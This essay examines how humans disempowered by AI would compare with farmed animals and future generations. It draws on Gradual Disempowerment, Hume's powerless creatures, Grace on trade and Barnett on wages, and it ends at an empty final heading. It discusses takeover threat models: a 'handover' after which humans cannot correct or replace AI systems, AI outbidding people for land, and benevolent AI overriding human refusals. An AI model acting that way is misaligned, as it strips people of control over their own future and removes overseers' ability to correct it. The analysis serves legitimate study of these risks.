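# How humans disempowered by AI would differ from animals and future generations

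## What the comparison claims and where it might fail

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Writers who worry about it usually picture a future in which AI systems do most of the work of the economy, the state and culture, while people live with decisions they no longer make. Humans already make decisions for two large groups, animals and people not yet born. Most ethical views give these groups' interests some weight, but neither group can advocate for its own interests. Each is a voiceless constituency that depends on a proxy, meaning any person, office or AI system that speaks for a group that cannot speak or is ignored.

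Disempowered humans might end up in a position similar to that of animals and future generations. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since humans can speak and protest, they built the AI systems, the systems learned from human writing, and humans, unlike future generations, already exist. It is less clear whether these differences would help humans much once they had lost power.

### How humans could lose influence without a takeover

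*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and markets serve people, to the extent that they do. The visible reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that economies, states and cultures have always needed human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human labour and thought.

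Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interest, get it to a customer who can pay because the customer also does work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI labour replaces human labour, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want. The state similarly needs taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who can refuse an order, and it has less reason to consult its citizens when it can fund itself from another source, such as oil. In culture, harmful ideologies have needed living human followers to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do. That limit would not apply to an ideology spread by AI systems.

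Humans could lose influence without AI systems plotting to take it. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defence fears falling behind a rival, so each replacement makes sense to the decision-maker. As human work loses value, people's deliberate controls over institutions weaken too. A union has little bargaining power when AI systems can do its members' jobs, and consumers with shrinking incomes have less say in what firms produce. People also cannot count on one institution to rescue them from another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would have money but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Making every AI system do exactly what its owner asks would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence.

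The whole argument rests on incentives. Its central premise is that institutions would drift once they stopped needing people. No society has yet been in that condition, so the evidence has to come from partial cases.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, one more extreme than the other. In the milder one, *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off. They might live on investments, redistribution or a basic income in a fast-growing economy but direct less and less of it, until almost all activity served purposes irrelevant to them. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft legislation and tell them what the law is. The cultural parallel is with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

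In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains for human necessities could lapse because people had too little money to spend on them. Some things might stay cheap. Kulveit and colleagues mention virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. In this scenario, they write, humans might become like cattle in an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend ...".

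The comparison seems fair as a claim about understanding and influence, but it fits less well on motive. A farmer feeds cattle because they are worth money. Disempowered humans would, by hypothesis, contribute very little to anyone's production, which removes the commercial reason for feeding them as well as for slaughtering them. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports a similar warning from the historian Jill Lepore about the "factory farming" of human life, but she blames people, specifically technology elites who put corporate control ahead of democratic government.

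Neither relative nor absolute disempowerment has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanence: surviving humans have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction, and they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Humans delegate decisions all the time without meeting the second condition, since they can still change the rules or take the authority back. They lose that ability at the handover, after which they can no longer correct or replace the AI systems that hold power. A rich population that has lost influence can still regain it before the handover but not afterward, even if its incomes and elections stay the same.

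### How voiceless groups fare now

Animals and future people cannot vote, and they cannot bargain because they cannot offer or withhold anything on conditions. They also cannot correct a representative who misjudges their interests, the way a client can dismiss a lawyer. A hen cannot tell a welfare charity that it has picked the wrong campaign, and people born in 2150 cannot remove the commissioner whom Wales appoints now to look after future generations.

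In other ways the two groups are nearly opposites. Animals exist now, so people can look for injuries or measure stress hormones, and can catch at least some of a proxy's mistakes that way. But animals have no language in which to say what they would prefer. Future people will have language and will presumably use it to criticize their ancestors' decisions, but those decisions will already have been made. Nobody can examine future people or ask them anything before they are born. People today can still guess a good deal about what future people will need, whereas they have much less basis for guessing what matters to a fish.

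The treatment of animals has a longer observable record than the treatment of future generations, and most of that record comes from farming. It comes close to showing what happens to a group that relies on regard alone, meaning the powerful party's concern for the weaker party regardless of what the powerful party gains or loses.

Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows a continuous rise over sixty years. Living conditions are harder to establish than deaths. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) uses estimates from the Sentience Institute, a research group,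 which put about 74% of the world's land livestock on factory farms, some 23 billion animals at any given time. Farmed fish add perhaps 111 billion more, but the estimates range from 39 to 216 billion, partly because official statistics record fish by weight rather than by number.

Most people say that they dislike how farms treat animals. In Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, the share of the US public who found specific methods unacceptable ranged from 71% (killing pigs in gas chambers) to 85% (battery cages for hens). Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* cites surveys with similar results from around the world, including from countries that eat a lot of meat. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) cites a survey in which about 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99%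 of farmed animals in the US live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian stayed around 5 to 6% from 1999 to 2018.

People can call a cage unacceptable in a survey without paying more for eggs, so such surveys may not measure how they would act. Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle that people report, meaning the beings whose interests they say matter, from the circle that their choices imply. Farmed animals are in the reported circle but mostly outside the implied one. The farming record may show that people stop acting on their concern for animals when it becomes expensive, or that they never had much concern. On either reading, professed concern is weak evidence of how more powerful AI systems would treat people.

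Regard for animals protects them better when it requires little sacrifice. Americans look after the dogs and cats in their homes, and most countries make cruelty to animals a crime, although the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy notes that these laws typically exempt farm animals. Regard may also protect animals better over time. Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer?* (2026) describes a twenty-six-storey pig farm in Ezhou, China, and a general pattern in which farms become fewer, larger and more brutal as countries get richer. It expresses the hope that further growth will improve animals' lives, as it has already given people cleaner air and safer workplaces. If that is right, this bad period for farmed animals will end, but it has lasted sixty years so far and affects more animals each year.

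### The four differences, and a test for them

Humans differ from both animals and future people, though not always in the same ways. The table shows which comparison each difference undermines and what humans could gain from it if it works.

| Difference | Does it separate humans from animals? | Does it separate humans from future people? | What it might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can speak and protest | Yes: animals have no language in which to object | Yes, for now: future people will speak only after others have decided | Information; leverage, if ignoring the protest costs something |
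| Humans built the systems | Yes: animals did not design the humans who rule them | Yes: future people have no hand in the institutions that decide for them | Leverage, if the builders keep some control; perhaps regard |
| The systems learned from human writing | Yes: animals have left no writing to learn from | Partly: future people have written nothing, but the humans deciding for them know human needs at first hand | Information; perhaps regard |
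| Humans exist now | No: animals exist now too | Yes | Information, since anyone can observe their condition; leverage, if they act before the handover |

Existing now distinguishes humans from future people but not from animals, since the 23 billion land animals on factory farms also exist now. If existing now helps humans, it must be because it lets them do something those animals cannot, such as organise, in which case the benefit comes partly from speech.

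The last column contains the first half of a test, which is that a difference improves humans' prospects only if it adds to regard, leverage or information. Leverage is the weaker party's ability to make the powerful party worse off for ignoring it. Information is what the powerful party knows about the weaker party's wants and condition. A difference that adds to none of these may make the analogy look less apt, but it gives nobody a reason or a means to treat humans better.

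Information is the weakest of the three on its own. The operators of the Ezhou tower watch their pigs with cameras and control their feeding and movement with machinery. They probably know more about those animals than most smallholders know about theirs, but they use that knowledge to produce pork. Knowing what someone wants helps that person only if whoever knows it also cares, or would lose something by ignoring it.

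The second half of the test is that the gain must outlast the handover. Strikes give workers leverage only while employers need them, and court orders protect people only while somebody with power obeys courts. Regard for humans is the most likely to last, because it does not depend on anything humans can still do. But farmed animals already have to rely on regard, and after the handover humans could not repair it if it faded or had been faulty from the start. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. People could correct these delegates before the handover but not afterwards, just as hens cannot correct the humans who advocate for them.

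Gains that end before the handover still have value because they might prevent it, which would be better than surviving it comfortably. But a good argument that a difference makes the handover less likely is not evidence that it would make life afterwards more bearable, or the reverse.

### Better off, or in a different kind of danger

How powerful AI systems will treat humans is a separate question from what they owe humans, and the farm figures show that the answers can be very different. Anthis and Paez argue that all beings capable of good or bad experiences deserve moral consideration, and someone could find that argument entirely convincing without expecting next year's slaughter total to fall. Similarly, humans might have a strong moral claim on AI systems because they built them, but no way to enforce it. A population in relative disempowerment might also get everything it needs and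 still not get what it is owed, if people are owed a say in their own future. Kulveit and colleagues count that case as an enormous loss even if quality of life never falls below today's.

One of two broad expectations is that the differences would leave humans better off than animals or future generations, because humans can talk, vote, own property and go to court. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation through which AI systems could hold assets, briefly makes this argument in response to the worry that such corporations would disempower people. It argues that where redistribution does not solve the problem, the remedy is political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

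The other answer is that the differences only change the kind of risk. On this view, the outcome depends on the power gap, the difference in strength and ability between those who decide and those who live with the decision. A wide enough gap makes human tools useless even if no one takes them away. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which humans keep voting rights and formal authority, but actual power has moved to automated processes that run the same way whether or not humans take part. Each time a decision bypasses people, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next one. In both papers, humans keep the vote, but the papers differ on whether it would still affect decisions.

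Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. The cattle comparison is singled out as a sign of this problem, since it assumes that AI systems will have neutralised or placated everyone. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less plausible.

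This is a serious objection to the forecast, but it matters less for the comparison, because nearly everything Jedlička describes happens before any handover, while humans still have something to withhold. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that humans could lose control permanently even while living at peace with AI.

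## The view that the power gap matters more than the differences

The best argument that the power gap matters more than the differences comes from the philosopher David Hume. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he considered creatures who could reason but could not fight back, and concluded that people would owe them kindness but not justice.

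Disempowered humans would have more in common with Hume's imaginary creatures than with animals. The creatures are rational, so presumably they can say what they want, and they exist at the same time as their masters. Hume does not suppose that they built their masters, or that the masters learned from their writing. If either were true, it could help the creatures only by making their masters kinder, because he stipulates that the creatures have no power.

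### When people need justice

Hume uses "justice" mostly to mean rules about property, and he thinks all their merit comes from their usefulness to the public. To show this, he imagines conditions in which the rules would be useless and asks whether anyone would still bother with them.

Hume argues that if nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would divide up goods or claim to own them, just as nobody claims to own the air, and "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice" would never have occurred to anyone. Property rules would also be pointless if people cared about everyone else as much as about themselves, which he thinks close families come near to doing. The rules also stop applying in a desperate shortage. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive without asking who owns it, and Hume doubts that this is a crime. A decent man who falls among ruffians may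 likewise seize any sword he can reach, since following the rules would no longer protect him or anybody else.

Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them. People favour themselves and their friends, but they can see the advantage of fair rules. The philosopher John Rawls later popularised the term *circumstances of justice* for the conditions under which justice applies at all. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, gives the standard list as moderate scarcity, limited benevolence and, more controversially, rough equality of power.

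Equality of power is on the list because of the powerless creatures. Hume describes them as "incapable of all resistance" and unable, however badly people treated them, to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". People would have to give them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but justice would not restrain how people treated them. The creatures could not really own anything either: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

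### The argument in steps

The first four steps below reconstruct Hume's reasoning, and the last two apply it to AI.

1. Justice is a set of conventions, and people have reason to keep them only because they are useful.
2. The conventions are useful when each party can make trouble for the other, so that each gains more from the other's restraint than it loses by its own.
3. A party that cannot resist or make its resentment felt cannot make trouble, so the stronger party gains nothing by restraining itself.
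4. Justice therefore does not apply between them, and the weaker party has only the stronger party's kindness to rely on.
5. After the handover, humans could not resist AI systems or make the systems feel the effects of their resentment.
6. After the handover, therefore, humans would have only the AI systems' kindness to rely on, however well they could reason and speak.

Step 3 can be challenged because it leaves the creatures out of the public. A rule that protected them would be extremely useful to them, so it is useless to the public only if they don't belong to it. As Cruise points out, when Hume writes that "no inconvenience ever results from the exercise of a power" so secure, he means no inconvenience for us. Hope (2010) denies that Hume treated justice as a bargain for mutual advantage. If Hope is right, steps 2 and 3 oversimplify Hume's view. But the challenge to step 3 weakens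 the argument more as an account of right and wrong than as a forecast. The forecast can hold as long as the strong count only their own inconvenience.

Even in relative disempowerment, people's investments would be worth something after the handover only as long as the AI systems running the courts and share registers continued to honour them. People might see no sign of this dependence in their daily lives.

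Zagorac (2015) reports in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that the political philosopher Brian Barry made humans the weak party in this argument in 1989, when he suggested that they might meet a technologically advanced species. Barry thought that on Hume's theory justice would then no longer apply even among humans. That seems hasty, because humans would still be roughly equal to one another and would still benefit from rules between them, at least for dividing whatever the stronger species let them keep.

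### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume then considers three real groups. He has no doubts about animals: "This is plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals". He leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason, and his argument does not depend on the answer.

Hume is more careful about colonised peoples, whom he calls "barbarous Indians". He writes that the superiority of Europeans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals, and that Europeans then threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, emphasises the word "imagine". Hume did believe Europeans were superior. But on Limongi's reading, he reports the comparison with animals as a European opinion without endorsing it, and he criticises Europeans for abandoning the humanity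 they owed even to animals.

This is the most worrying of the three cases for anyone hoping to rely on the kindness of the more powerful. In theory, compassion still protects the weak when justice no longer applies. But in the colonies, Europeans abandoned both justice and compassion because they believed the power gap was wide enough, whether or not it was.

The case of women is more encouraging. Hume says that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and barred them from owning property. Men were physically strong enough, if they stuck together, to keep up "this severe tyranny". Yet women were "commonly able to break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society through their "insinuation, address, and charms" ("address" here means a skilful manner, especially in conversation). If Hume is right, women used speech to win some of what they would otherwise have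 needed force to get.

Whether humans could repeat this with AI systems depends on why it worked. The men wanted the women's company and affection, and a woman could win over one man without persuading the rest. Limongi argues that women resisted from inside a society that had already included them emotionally, though not legally, and that this gave them a way to make their resentment felt. AI systems might not want company or affection from people, and might not be separate individuals whom people could win over one at a time.

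Women were also never as helpless as Hume's imaginary creatures. Limongi recalls an anecdote from one of Hume's essays, in which the Scythian women find their husbands drunk, chain them up and put out their eyes to make them dependent. Hume called this barbarous but blamed men for abusing their authority. Wives can take revenge on oppressive husbands who drink and sleep in the same house, but after a handover, humans by definition could not take revenge on AI systems.

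Limongi is more hopeful about the passage as a whole. She arranges the three groups on a scale, with animals closest to the powerless creatures and women furthest away, and argues that living together can move a group along it. It does so through what Hume called sympathy. Someone who sees signs of a passion in another being comes to feel something similar, so no creature living among people is wholly unable to make its resentment felt. But sympathy depends on how the stronger party's mind works, and Hume was describing human minds. Even human sympathy has done little for pigs, which have lived alongside people for thousands of years.

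### Resentment that nobody has to notice

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), thinks Hume added the condition about power because he had women in mind. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not mention equality of power, but it had a chapter on the extra duties of chastity and modesty that convention imposed on women. That chapter naturally raised the question of whether women had been parties to the convention or men had agreed on it among themselves.

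Baier points out that the powerless creatures can obey orders, hand over possessions and resent their position, and lack only the power to make anyone suffer for it. A dissatisfied human population could likewise understand exactly what had happened to it and object articulately without changing its position.

Baier also finds a gap in the argument, because people who have no part in making rules can still benefit from them. Children, for example, have rights although they do not legislate. She suggests that the most charitable reading of Hume is that the conventions of the strong "cannot be depended on" to protect the weak. This weakens step 4 from the claim that justice is impossible to the more plausible claim that it is unreliable.

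The example of children gives humans little reason for optimism, though. Children have enforceable rights because some adults are willing to enforce them against other adults. Disempowered humans would similarly need AI systems able and willing to restrain other AI systems on their behalf.

Taylor (2019) defends resentment in *Resentment, Empathy and Indignation*, arguing that it also deters injury, creates solidarity and preserves dignity. Resentment deters only those who have something to fear, so the resentment of powerless people would not deter AI systems. It might still preserve their solidarity and dignity, which would make life under AI systems more bearable but give those systems no reason to behave better.

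### Strength or mutual need?

Cruise argues that the condition Hume had in mind was interdependence, not strength. Many animals are stronger than people, and that has not brought them under the rules of justice. Cruise's main evidence is that Hume tests each condition by describing an extreme on either side of it. For this condition, the extremes are the powerless creatures and imaginary humans who can each survive and reproduce alone, and who therefore have no use for society or justice. The main difference between these extremes is dependence rather than strength. The creatures depend completely on others and the solitary humans depend on no one, so the condition in between must be interdependence.

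Cruise's reading makes Hume's theory less brutal, since justice no longer stops applying once one side could win a fight. But it may be worse for disempowered humans. If justice depends on mutual need, it could gradually stop applying to them as the economy stopped depending on them, even while they still had armies that would have protected their claim to justice if strength were the condition. Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of dependence. On Cruise's reading, humans could prevent this outcome only by keeping something to offer, for example through trade.

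Cruise thinks the strong can still have moral obligations to the powerless. On his reading of Hume, people have a moral obligation whenever an impartial observer would disapprove of their failing to act, and only some of these obligations are matters of justice. He puts future generations in the same category as the powerless creatures, since nobody can cooperate with them either, and says that people may still have quite strict duties to treat them well.

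### How far kindness protects

Strict duties help the weak only if the strong act on them. Zagorac examines the protection that Hume leaves to the powerless. Hume calls it humanity, meaning a disinterested preference for the wellbeing of others, and Zagorac concludes that it is better than nothing but not enough.

Part of the trouble is that people can sympathise with any creature that suffers, but they mostly help those close to them. Americans who tell pollsters that battery cages are unacceptable, and then buy the eggs, are an example. Hume thought it sensible for people to favour those close to them, because otherwise they would spread their efforts too thin. On his account, even helping people close by is largely optional, though there are some definite duties, such as those of parents to their children and of the rich to the needy. He admires generosity to strangers, but does not think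 a person is vicious for doing nothing to help distant sufferers.

Zagorac also notes that "gentle usage" leaves the inequality in place. The strong treat the weak considerately within an arrangement that keeps them weak, and they don't owe the weak protection for any interest that conflicts with their own. For humans living beside an expanding AI economy, the unprotected interests might be the ones that matter most, such as their interest in farmland and fresh water.

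Kindness can also go wrong when the strong are sincere. Zagorac borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers on an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces ecological collapse. The inhabitants understand the danger and know they would live at least as well on another planet, but refuse to leave. The travellers move them anyway, convinced they are doing good.

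Some people will think the travellers were right, since the alternative was to let everyone die. Even so, the inhabitants had no say. They told the travellers what they wanted, and the travellers understood them and cared about them, but nothing obliged the travellers to accept a refusal.

Zagorac allows that the weak could find a way to resist and use it to change the rules, or that the strong could decide for themselves that gentle usage was inadequate and bring the weak under the protection of justice. After the handover, only the second would be possible, and humans could not make it happen.

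### Rights that do not depend on strength

Many philosophers reject the argument at step 1. Cruise lists several, among them Brian Barry, Martha Nussbaum and Allen Buchanan, who worry that Hume's theory fails the people who most need justice. A main purpose of justice is to protect the weak from the strong, so a great inequality of power should make justice more urgent. Buchanan asked whether such a theory would let people use those who contribute nothing for pain research or bullet testing, or bronze them to make lifelike statues. Cruise answers that it would not, because all of these would violate moral duties other than justice.

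Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that people can see that injustice is wrong without considering whether justice is useful. On Reid's view, deliberately injuring someone is unjust whether or not any convention forbids it. Cruise replies that many injuries cannot exist without conventions, since nobody can steal where there is no property, and suspects that the disagreement may be about the meaning of the word "justice". Followers of Immanuel Kant would go further than Reid and say that any being that can reason about how it ought to act has a claim to respect, regardless of its strength. Hume's creatures and disempowered humans would both have that claim in full.

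This seems a more plausible account than Hume's of what the strong owe the weak. It is hard to believe that people would lose their claim not to be robbed when they lost the ability to stop a robbery. But keeping the claim would not make the robbery any less likely. Once the weak can no longer enforce a right themselves, it changes what they can expect only if somebody with power believes in it and acts on that belief, which makes it another form of regard.

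It may still be a better form. An AI system that merely wished people well would behave like the travellers on the spaceship. One that believed people had rights would have to ask them first, and sometimes accept an answer it thought foolish. People designing AI systems before the handover therefore have a reason to care which of the two they produce. Neither is guaranteed to last. Europeans had rules of justice among themselves, but by Hume's account they discarded them in the colonies.

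### Why the weak might prefer mercy

Malcolm Bull, a professor of art and the history of ideas at Oxford who wrote *On Mercy* (2019), thinks people are wrong to rank justice above mercy. In The Irish Times' *Why humans need mercy more than justice to survive*, he says that people live without justice all the time, but "without mercy we are dead". Nobody can guard against every threat at every moment, so everyone's survival depends on others not using their full power to harm them. Countries without nuclear weapons already depend in this way on countries that have them.

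Bull defines mercy as doing less harm than one could, or than is normal. He thinks it can extend to beings whom justice leaves out, because it does not depend on membership of a society or on agreed rules. He told The Irish Times that justice is at its most merciless towards those to whom people think it does not apply. He thinks humans could realistically find themselves at the mercy of a future superintelligence, and that this prospect is useful to consider because it reminds political theorists that the people doing the thinking may not be the most powerful agents around.

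Bull's case for mercy starts from much the same facts as Hume's argument. If humans fall outside the rules that AI systems keep with one another, perfecting those rules will not help humans, but a general reluctance to do harm might. However, Bull sets a very low standard, counting an action as merciful if it is more merciful than the existing norm, so giving farmed hens slightly larger cages would qualify. Restraint may also be the wrong thing to ask for in absolute disempowerment, because people would need someone to provide for them, and an AI system could refrain from attacking anyone without doing that.

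An older complaint is that mercy turns citizens into subjects who have no rights. In *Interview with Malcolm Bull* (Fletcher 2020), Bull says this complaint has some merit, but he replies that those who show mercy have no rights over their subjects either, only power, and that the subjects are free to resist. He expects this resistance to push politics slowly towards equality, because rulers can stay in charge only by continually reducing the harm they do.

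After the handover, no human would be able to apply pressure. Bull recognises this problem for animals, and says the result where the weak cannot fight back is "war tempered by mercy, rather than politics per se". He told Fletcher that animals and future generations therefore need virtual representatives who will act in their interests and fight for them if necessary. He says his theory applies equally well to relations with superintelligent robots. Disempowered humans' representatives would themselves have to be AI systems, strong enough to oppose other AI systems and willing to do so for people who might have nothing to give them in return.

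## The view that language, trade and law set humans apart

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to the hope that powerful AI systems would trade with people instead of pushing them aside. The reasoning resembles Hume's about powerless creatures, since nobody needs to negotiate for what they can take by force. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023), in an essay named after this reply, thinks it is wrong about ants. She argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, whereas AI systems can communicate with people.

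If Grace is right, language lets humans make deals as well as complain. Property, contracts and courts all depend on people making deals and remembering them. Animals have none of these tools. Optimists expect humans to keep using them in a world that AI systems run.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for. Grace suggests cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks. People can't get this work by stealing, because all they can take from ants by force is dirt and tiny mouthfuls of food. She thinks the slogan convinces people because they picture trade as a swap of existing objects, which a stronger party could seize.

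Grace also estimates what ants would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would eat 2 kilograms of sugar, worth roughly $3. She raises the wage to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To guess how much work they would do, she starts from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so ants might clean it for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. The numbers are guesses, but sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

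People don't trade with ants because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them anything in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a commitment they made five minutes ago. Grace argues that AI systems could still make useful deals with people even if they think in concepts people can't follow, because such deals need very few shared concepts. With ants, "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be a useful deal, and any human could understand it.

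The weaker side in that example might also get a bad deal. Ants that agreed to leave a kitchen would lose it in exchange for their lives. Grace imagines paying them with a plate of honey in the garden, but a householder who didn't care about ants would never spend more on honey than on poison. Language also makes it easier to coerce people, as slave owners did with the people they enslaved, because anyone who can understand an offer can understand a threat.

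Grace concedes that humans will at some point have less to offer AI systems than ants could offer humans if ants and humans could talk, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people do. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to move out of the way. Her argument is a good answer to the claim that trade would be impossible, but it doesn't establish how much humans would earn from trade.

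### Trade that does not pay for food

Economists have a standard reason to expect trade between very unequal parties. Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a job if they give up less other work to do it than the other party would. Even a worker who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. Suppose an AI system and a human can each spend a day translating pages or sorting parcels:

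| Worker | Pages translated in a day | Parcels sorted in a day | Pages given up per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but the human should sort parcels because the human gives up only one page of translation for each parcel, while the AI system gives up ten. If customers pay 5 cents a page, a human who translates all day earns 50 cents. An AI system that stops to sort ten parcels gives up 100 pages, worth $5. So any wage between 50 cents and $5 for sorting those ten parcels makes both better off. But if a day's food costs $8, the human can't live on even the highest of these wages. If the price of a page then falls to 1 cent, the highest wage the AI system would pay falls to $1.

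Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages for human labour in general below what workers need to live on. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses a textbook formula for an economy's output, Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ. Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows, unless capital or technology grows enough to make up for it. AGI would have the effect of an enormous increase in labour, so it could lower wages in the same way.

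Investment could produce more factories, but not more land. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour alone grows tenfold, the wage falls to about 40% of its old level. If capital grows tenfold as well, the wage recovers to 79%. If both grow a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls to half its old level, and technology has to double to restore it.

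Barnett thinks technology might well improve that fast for many years, and wages could rise in the meantime. But it can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages couldn't stay below the cost of food then, because workers starved and labor became scarcer. With AGI, the floor would be the cost of running an AI worker, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

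Employment might therefore be a poor measure of how people were doing. In one simulated labour market in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI that matches the average human working alone cuts specialists' wages by 30% and coordinators' wages by 46%, while employment stays the same. Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends, state support or charity. If he is right about wages, though, they could not survive by trading their labour alone.

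### What happened to working horses

Working horses are the usual historical example, and for most of a century they gave grounds for optimism. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes how railways wiped out long-distance coaches, with 29 a day between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But the trains created so much local carrying that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

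Then engines became good enough to replace horses at nearly everything. American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Horses never lost their comparative advantage. In an example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A horse that ploughs one acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that extra hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

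Falling prices helped horses compete with tractors for decades. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value, after inflation, and feed had become cheaper too. People might similarly keep their jobs for a while by accepting lower pay. Cheap feed didn't save the horses in the end, perhaps because farmers still had to pay for stables and vets and spend time on the animals. *Learning more from horse employment history* acknowledges that this weakens the comparison, since AI could reduce the whole cost of living, not just the price of food.

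The horses' end was less violent than people often suggest. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* quotes a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which owners sell many of their unwanted horses to meatpackers, who turn them into dog food and glue. But Olmstead and Rhode report that only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and that the share stayed below half even at its later peak. Many farmers kept their old animals out of fondness, but the population still shrank because breeders raised fewer colts once a grown horse sold for less than it cost to rear.

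Nobody breeds humans for work, so they wouldn't disappear as working horses did when employers stopped needing them. But they would still need land to feed themselves. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest mostly to grow food and fibre for people. Farm horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

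### Being useful and being in the way

People gave pasture to cattle because they wanted milk and meat, but they also slaughter cattle to meet that demand, so a group that nobody needs might escape the worst treatment. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested that people kill pigs because pigs consist of something people can use, and that AI systems might see humans the same way. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, replied that people eat pigs because pork in particular is good food, and almost nothing else in the universe is as good to eat. AI systems would gain very little from using human bodies as raw material, since most of the matter that humans control is outside their bodies.

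This seems right, and it makes a human equivalent of the factory farm less likely. But it also suggests that AI systems would gain much more by taking what humans own than by using humans themselves. Sloths, which also came up in the interview, illustrate the difference. Hardly anyone wants anything from a sloth, but people cut down the forests where sloths live. Assadi responded that sloths can't understand land ownership or negotiate for a reserve.

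Barnett, like Kulveit and colleagues, imagines AI systems outbidding people for land until wages no longer buy enough food. Someone who owned farmland could eat its crops or rent it out for a very high price, but someone with only labour to sell could do neither.

### Humans as landlords and shareholders

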